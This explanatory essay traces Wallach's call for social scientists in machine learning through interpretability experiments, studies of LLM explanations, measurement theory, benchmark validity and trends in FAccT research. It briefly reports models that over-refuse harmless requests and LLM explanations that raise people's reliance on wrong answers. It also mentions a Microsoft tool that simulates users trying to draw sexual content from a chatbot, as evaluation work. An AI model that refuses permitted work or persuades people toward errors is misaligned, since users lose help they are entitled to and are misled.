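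In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw one of the four presentations or had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model considered twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

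The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its price was far too high. People who could see that figure might have been expected to notice the problem, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box. Three more experiments investigated why:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the workings on correcting the model's mistakes |
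|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The researchers think information overload makes people overlook the odd layout, because they are busy with the model's numbers. The warning in the fourth experiment drew attention back to the layout, and making an estimate first probably did the same in the third. The participants were ordinary people working on one task with a simple model, so experienced professionals might do better.

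The researchers themselves benefited because they could read the model. They saw how much weight it put on bathrooms, realized that extra bathrooms would make its predictions wrong, and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. The experiments therefore support Wallach's demand for interpretability more strongly for developers and auditors, who have time to look for a model's weaknesses, than for people using it to make one decision after another.

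### Explanations from language models

Recent studies have tested explanations written by large language models, which give reasons to believe an answer but do not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI answer. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67% to 78% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 22% to 17% when the AI was wrong. Links to sources, without an explanation, raised accuracy to 32% when the AI was wrong. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictions.

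In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Explanations from GPT-4o, by then an old model, made people follow its predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve.

Other results are more favorable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting demand for bicycles made somewhat smaller errors with a transparent model than with a black box, though this was only a descriptive trend. For *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,302 people in 2019 to classify sentences from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The explanations only listed the words that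 had most influenced the AI. On sentences that the AI classified correctly but people without AI help had got wrong, accuracy was 76% with the AI's prediction alone and 89% with an explanation added. Results among clinicians are mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies of performance and found that explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

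*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of two earlier studies, suggests why results vary so much. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive, because in the second task they added almost no information that people could use. This fits the other experiments fairly well. Picking out the important words helps someone who can't read a radiology report, but showing a price per bathroom doesn't draw attention to a strange floor plan.

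### Findings and their uncertainty

Accounts of the 2014 talk name its fourth heading, findings, but give no details of what it covered. The closest available material is the Viewpoint's advice to analyze errors in detail and to represent uncertainty. Breaking errors down by group leaves fewer cases in each group, so the error estimates are less certain.

The usual way to express this is a 95% interval. If a team tested a model on many different samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* cases, the interval is approximately

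$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model might be right 95% of the time overall but only half the time for a minority. If the test included 100 people from the minority, the confidence interval for their 50% would be plus or minus about 10 points. With 20 people, it would be plus or minus about 22 points. The interval for the overall 95%, measured on 1,000 cases, would be only plus or minus 1.4 points, so the model's average accuracy can look precise even when the team knows very little about its accuracy for the minority.

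If the model is nearly perfect for everyone else, even the widest of these intervals is enough to show that something is wrong. Smaller gaps are harder to establish. If accuracy is 90% for the majority and 85% on 100 minority cases, the minority's interval is plus or minus 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Halving an interval takes four times as many cases.

The formula accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the sample, so it gives the same interval even when the labels are wrong or some kinds of people are missing from the data. Wallach noted that many social scientists use Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher states prior beliefs and assumptions openly and then updates them with data. The result is a range of plausible values, and readers who dispute an assumption can change it and see how much the range changes.

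Wallach did not follow her own advice about uncertainty when she described the North Carolina experiment in the Viewpoint. She reported the effect of the note about other counties without a margin of error. The difference in compliance was 14 points, plus or minus about 22, so on those figures alone the note could have raised compliance by as much as 36 points or lowered it by 8.

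## Social scientists in machine learning since 2014

### Wallach's proposal and O'Neil's objection

O'Neil did not record why Wallach wanted social scientists to work with machine learning specialists. In 2018 Wallach gave one reason, which is that social scientists are already familiar with the ethical problems of using data about people, while most computer scientists are new to them. A sociologist who studies hiring, for example, has to ask before starting whether the data could embarrass anyone and what a mistake would do to them, which someone who has only trained models to read handwriting or play chess has never had to do.

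This reason has limits. Social scientists mostly learn these habits by doing research, where a mistake usually leads to a wrong conclusion about a group. A lender uses a model to turn down individual applicants, and a lawyer might be more useful than someone who knows how to run an ethical survey in deciding how those applicants should be able to appeal.

O'Neil raised a practical objection on mathbabe. Technology companies such as Bell Labs and Microsoft had a remarkable history of employing social scientists, she wrote, but she saw nothing like it in finance and no sign of it coming. So nobody could count on a social scientist being there when an important model was about to go into use. A bank could solve this by hiring social scientists. Otherwise, someone would have to turn what social scientists know into a procedure that people without their training could follow, which is roughly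 what Wallach later did.

Grimmer (2014), a political scientist, made a related argument in *We Are All Social Scientists Now*, which went online on 31 December, 12 days after Wallach's essay. The article was part of a journal symposium on whether big data, causal inference and formal theory were pulling political science in contradictory directions. *CSS*, a set of teaching notes on computational social science, cites Grimmer for the view that big data requires the same standards as small data, including careful research design, sampling and measurement. On that view, a computer scientist who uses a huge data set to study people is doing social science and should meet its standards, as Grimmer's title suggests.

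Grimmer's standards help researchers reach correct conclusions, while Wallach's reason in 2018 was to avoid harm. These aims often coincide in practice. The pothole reports from Boston's Street Bump app would have been an unrepresentative sample of the city's roads, and for the same reason an unfair basis for repairing them. In the same symposium as Grimmer, Monroe, Pan and colleagues (2015) added that social scientists also benefit, because big data lets them answer new questions without giving up their existing methods.

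### The conference and Microsoft's research groups

The FAT/ML workshops led to an academic conference, now called FAccT, which published its first papers in 2018. Barocas, who had organized the Montreal workshop with Hardt, co-founded the conference, according to Data & Society's profile *Solon Barocas*. The conference changed its name from FAT\* just after its 2020 meeting, according to a historical note in ACM FAccT's *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees*.

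The 2019 program, which ACM FAccT has kept online, looks much more like what Wallach proposed than the 2014 workshop did. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, gave one keynote, and Deirdre Mulligan gave the other, on administrative law and design. There were sessions on economic models and on law and policy, and a tutorial by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization. Wallach chaired the opening paper session, where Passi and Barocas presented their study of the car loan company. She also helped give a tutorial on the difficulties of bringing fairness research into industry.

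Microsoft's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics has a similar mix. Microsoft Research's *FATE* lists sociology, anthropology, media studies, political science and law among the fields the group draws on. The World Economic Forum names Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political contexts of large-scale data, as one of the group's founders. Microsoft Research lists Crawford, Barocas, Wallach, Agathe Balayn, Wesley Deng, Miro Dudík, Darya Moldavskaya and Jenn Wortman Vaughan among its members.

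Wallach anticipated these developments in her essay, but there is no good evidence that the essay caused them. Hardt and Barocas had already started the workshops when they invited her to speak, and several people founded the conference and FATE. None of the accounts of how these bodies began credits the essay. Wallach founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) herself, eight years after the talk, which is good evidence that she kept pursuing the idea but not that the essay persuaded anyone else.

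STAC also doesn't quite match the original proposal. Of the ten members that Microsoft Research lists, seven are applied scientists, one is a linguist, and none is titled social scientist. Job titles don't reliably show what people trained in, but much of the social science seems to come from the center's methods and outside partners. According to Microsoft Research, those methods include measurement theory and speech act theory, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do by saying something, such as promising or insulting.

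*Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Ray's 2024 feature for Microsoft's website, describes how Wallach's team works. When customers, researchers or internal testers find a possible risk, the team defines it and measures how common it is. Engineers try to fix it, and the team then measures again. In 2023, for example, the team worked with Microsoft's accessibility staff and with community leaders to establish how an AI system's responses can demean people with disabilities. Managers use such measurements to decide whether a system is ready to release, although Ray gives no example of a release they delayed.

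Microsoft has also put some of this work into a product. The software simulates a user trying, for example, to get sexual content out of a chatbot, then rates the replies against written guidelines. Experts regularly audit the ratings. A bank with no social scientists could buy the tool and benefit from definitions that social scientists helped write, but those definitions might not suit the bank's customers.

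### Measuring an abstract concept

Measurement theory is the social science of defining abstract concepts, measuring them and checking that the measurements are valid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), presented at FAccT in March 2021, applied it to fairness in computer systems. Jacobs and Wallach asked whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result, and whether it is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

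The most developed version of the idea came four years later. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that people who test generative AI face a problem social scientists have worked on for more than 50 years. Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "stereotyping" directly, any more than "democracy" or "ideology", and people disagree about what the words mean. Wallach and her 19 co-authors, most of them at Microsoft, adapted a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels, which they illustrate with the task of measuring how much a language model's output demeans social groups:

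1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any social group.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The team chooses some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then consults research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics to find out what demeaning text looks like, and lists patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease.
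3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of counting. They include the guidelines for the people who label the text and the rule for combining their counts.
4. The measurements are the numbers that result. If a reply compares disabled people to objects twice and to a disease once, it scores 3.

The team has to choose who identifies the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at recognizing them, members of the groups know what it is like to be a target, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. The team also has to decide which outputs to sample, since a score from one kind of conversation may not apply to another. Adding up the counts without weighting them treats a comparison to a disease as no worse than a comparison to an object, which some people will dispute.

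Wallach and colleagues want teams to write the definition before they build the instruments so that more people can take part in such disputes. A disabled person who can't read code can still read a list of patterns and object that something is missing. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so the results may mix two concepts.

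The same problem arises in measuring how much of its training data a model repeats. Someone has to decide whether a repeated passage must be at least 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long to count, and whether a translation counts. These decisions could matter a great deal in a copyright dispute.

An abstract concept has no answer key to check the measurements against, so researchers have to collect several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues use seven tests, for which they cite Jacobs and Wallach:

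| Test | Question | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look reasonable? | The list of patterns leaves out common slurs |
| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | The list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same or similar concepts? | Human labelers and a classifier trained to find the same patterns get different results |
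| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores only show how hostile a text is |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | The scores have no connection with user complaints, although demeaning text often causes them |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things outside the measure? | The scores can't predict whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups |
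| Consequential validity | What happens because of the measurement? | A filter based on the scores blocks disabled people who want help writing about their own lives |

A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others, and it may work for one purpose but not another. Wallach and colleagues therefore want teams to check a measure again in each new setting, with stricter standards where more is at stake. They admit that there is no definite answer to how much validity is enough.

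### Objections and replies

Wallach and colleagues also reply to objections they have heard in conversation. One is that existing evaluations are flawed but more or less work. They answer that this is no longer good enough when companies use generative AI in so many real settings. Another objection comes from people who say they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework will then take little effort, and that writing the assumptions down will let other people check them. Comparing a measure with a labeled data set, which many researchers consider sufficient, is only one narrow kind of check.

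Another objection is that evaluating generative AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so much of what is worth measuring is social. They agree with critics that getting machine learning researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, but add that any other way of improving evaluations would too.

Their reply to people without the time, money or desire to talk to social scientists is the most relevant to O'Neil's objection. They say that such people can still use the framework, though talking to social scientists is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. These conversations are most useful while defining the concept and checking the measure. This makes the framework usable at a bank with no social scientists, but it is also a retreat from Wallach's position in 2018, when she called working with social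 scientists the most important of her recommendations. A team that follows the steps alone could produce a very precise definition that the people it affects would reject.

The replies make a good case that current evaluations are poor, but a weaker one that this framework would lead to better decisions. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the framework with examples but don't compare evaluations that used it with ones that didn't. They also acknowledge that better measurements won't necessarily improve how companies develop and use AI.

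### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence of validity, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

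The benchmarks are all older than the 2025 framework, so these figures do not measure its influence, but they are a useful baseline for measuring it later. The figures also leave out many tests that companies publish without peer review. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how most AI researchers make the problem worse by reporting a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself, such as reporting a high score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning".

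Other researchers show some signs of adopting the ideas. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) presents Jacobs and Wallach's tests as a way to evaluate language models that judge other models' output. The most thorough application so far is by a group that includes Wallach and Jacobs themselves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked for convergent and discriminant validity. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the scoring was unreliable.

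Their method compares rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, the models that do well on one should also do well on the other. The Spearman correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To find out whether a bias benchmark is really a test of reasoning, Desai and colleagues subtract one average from another:

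$$R = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}}$$

The bars denote averages over the reasoning benchmarks and over the other bias benchmarks. If *R* is positive, the benchmark has more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

They tried this on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark. One of its questions is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may be bad at reasoning. For BBQ's accuracy score, *R* was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, so a new model could appear less biased just because it reasons better.

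Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks. That makes it hard to say that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, but a bias test that mainly rewards general ability would be no better than one that rewards reasoning. They also found that scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

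Other benchmarks did well. Tests of refusal check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and tests of over-refusal check whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that scored high on refusal tended to score low on over-refusal, as expected of overcautious models. Benchmarks for safety concepts often agreed poorly with one another, but they may still be good, since a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated problems.

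### Who does the research

Borrowing social scientists' methods is easier than working with them, and the record on working with them is mixed. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues classified 224 papers from the conference's first four years. About 61% belonged to science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 30% to the humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% to law, with some papers in more than one category. Ready-made data sets were used in 75 papers and original ones in 23, so by Wallach's contrast between the data computer scientists and social scientists use, FAccT still resembled a computer science conference.

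Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people involved with the conference. On a five-point scale, respondents gave it an average of 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines. They were less positive about how reviewers from different backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review, giving an average of 3.11. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. One respondent complained that some people read a handful of papers outside their own field and then think they can contribute to it.

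In AI research as a whole, the trend runs against Wallach's proposal. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analyzed about 100,000 papers from 2014 to 2024. They trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems, and used each author's earlier publications to work out their discipline. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars devoted 21% of their sentences to such matters, compared with 8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers. But the share of all such sentences that came from each kind of team changed dramatically:

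| Team | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Only computer scientists and engineers | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| All other teams | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The last row covers teams with natural scientists or medical researchers. Some of these teams also included social scientists, so the 3.8% understates social scientists' involvement. The method may also count computational social scientists as computer scientists if they publish mostly in computer science. Even so, the decline is too large to dismiss. Computer scientists did take up the social questions Wallach wanted them to consider, but increasingly without social scientists on the team.

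A company that hires critics may not listen to them. Timnit Gebru, once a postdoctoral researcher in Microsoft's FATE group, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI research team when Google fired her in December 2020. According to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. O'Neil had worried that companies would have no such experts, but experts may also be unable to stop a bad model if the company can dismiss them.
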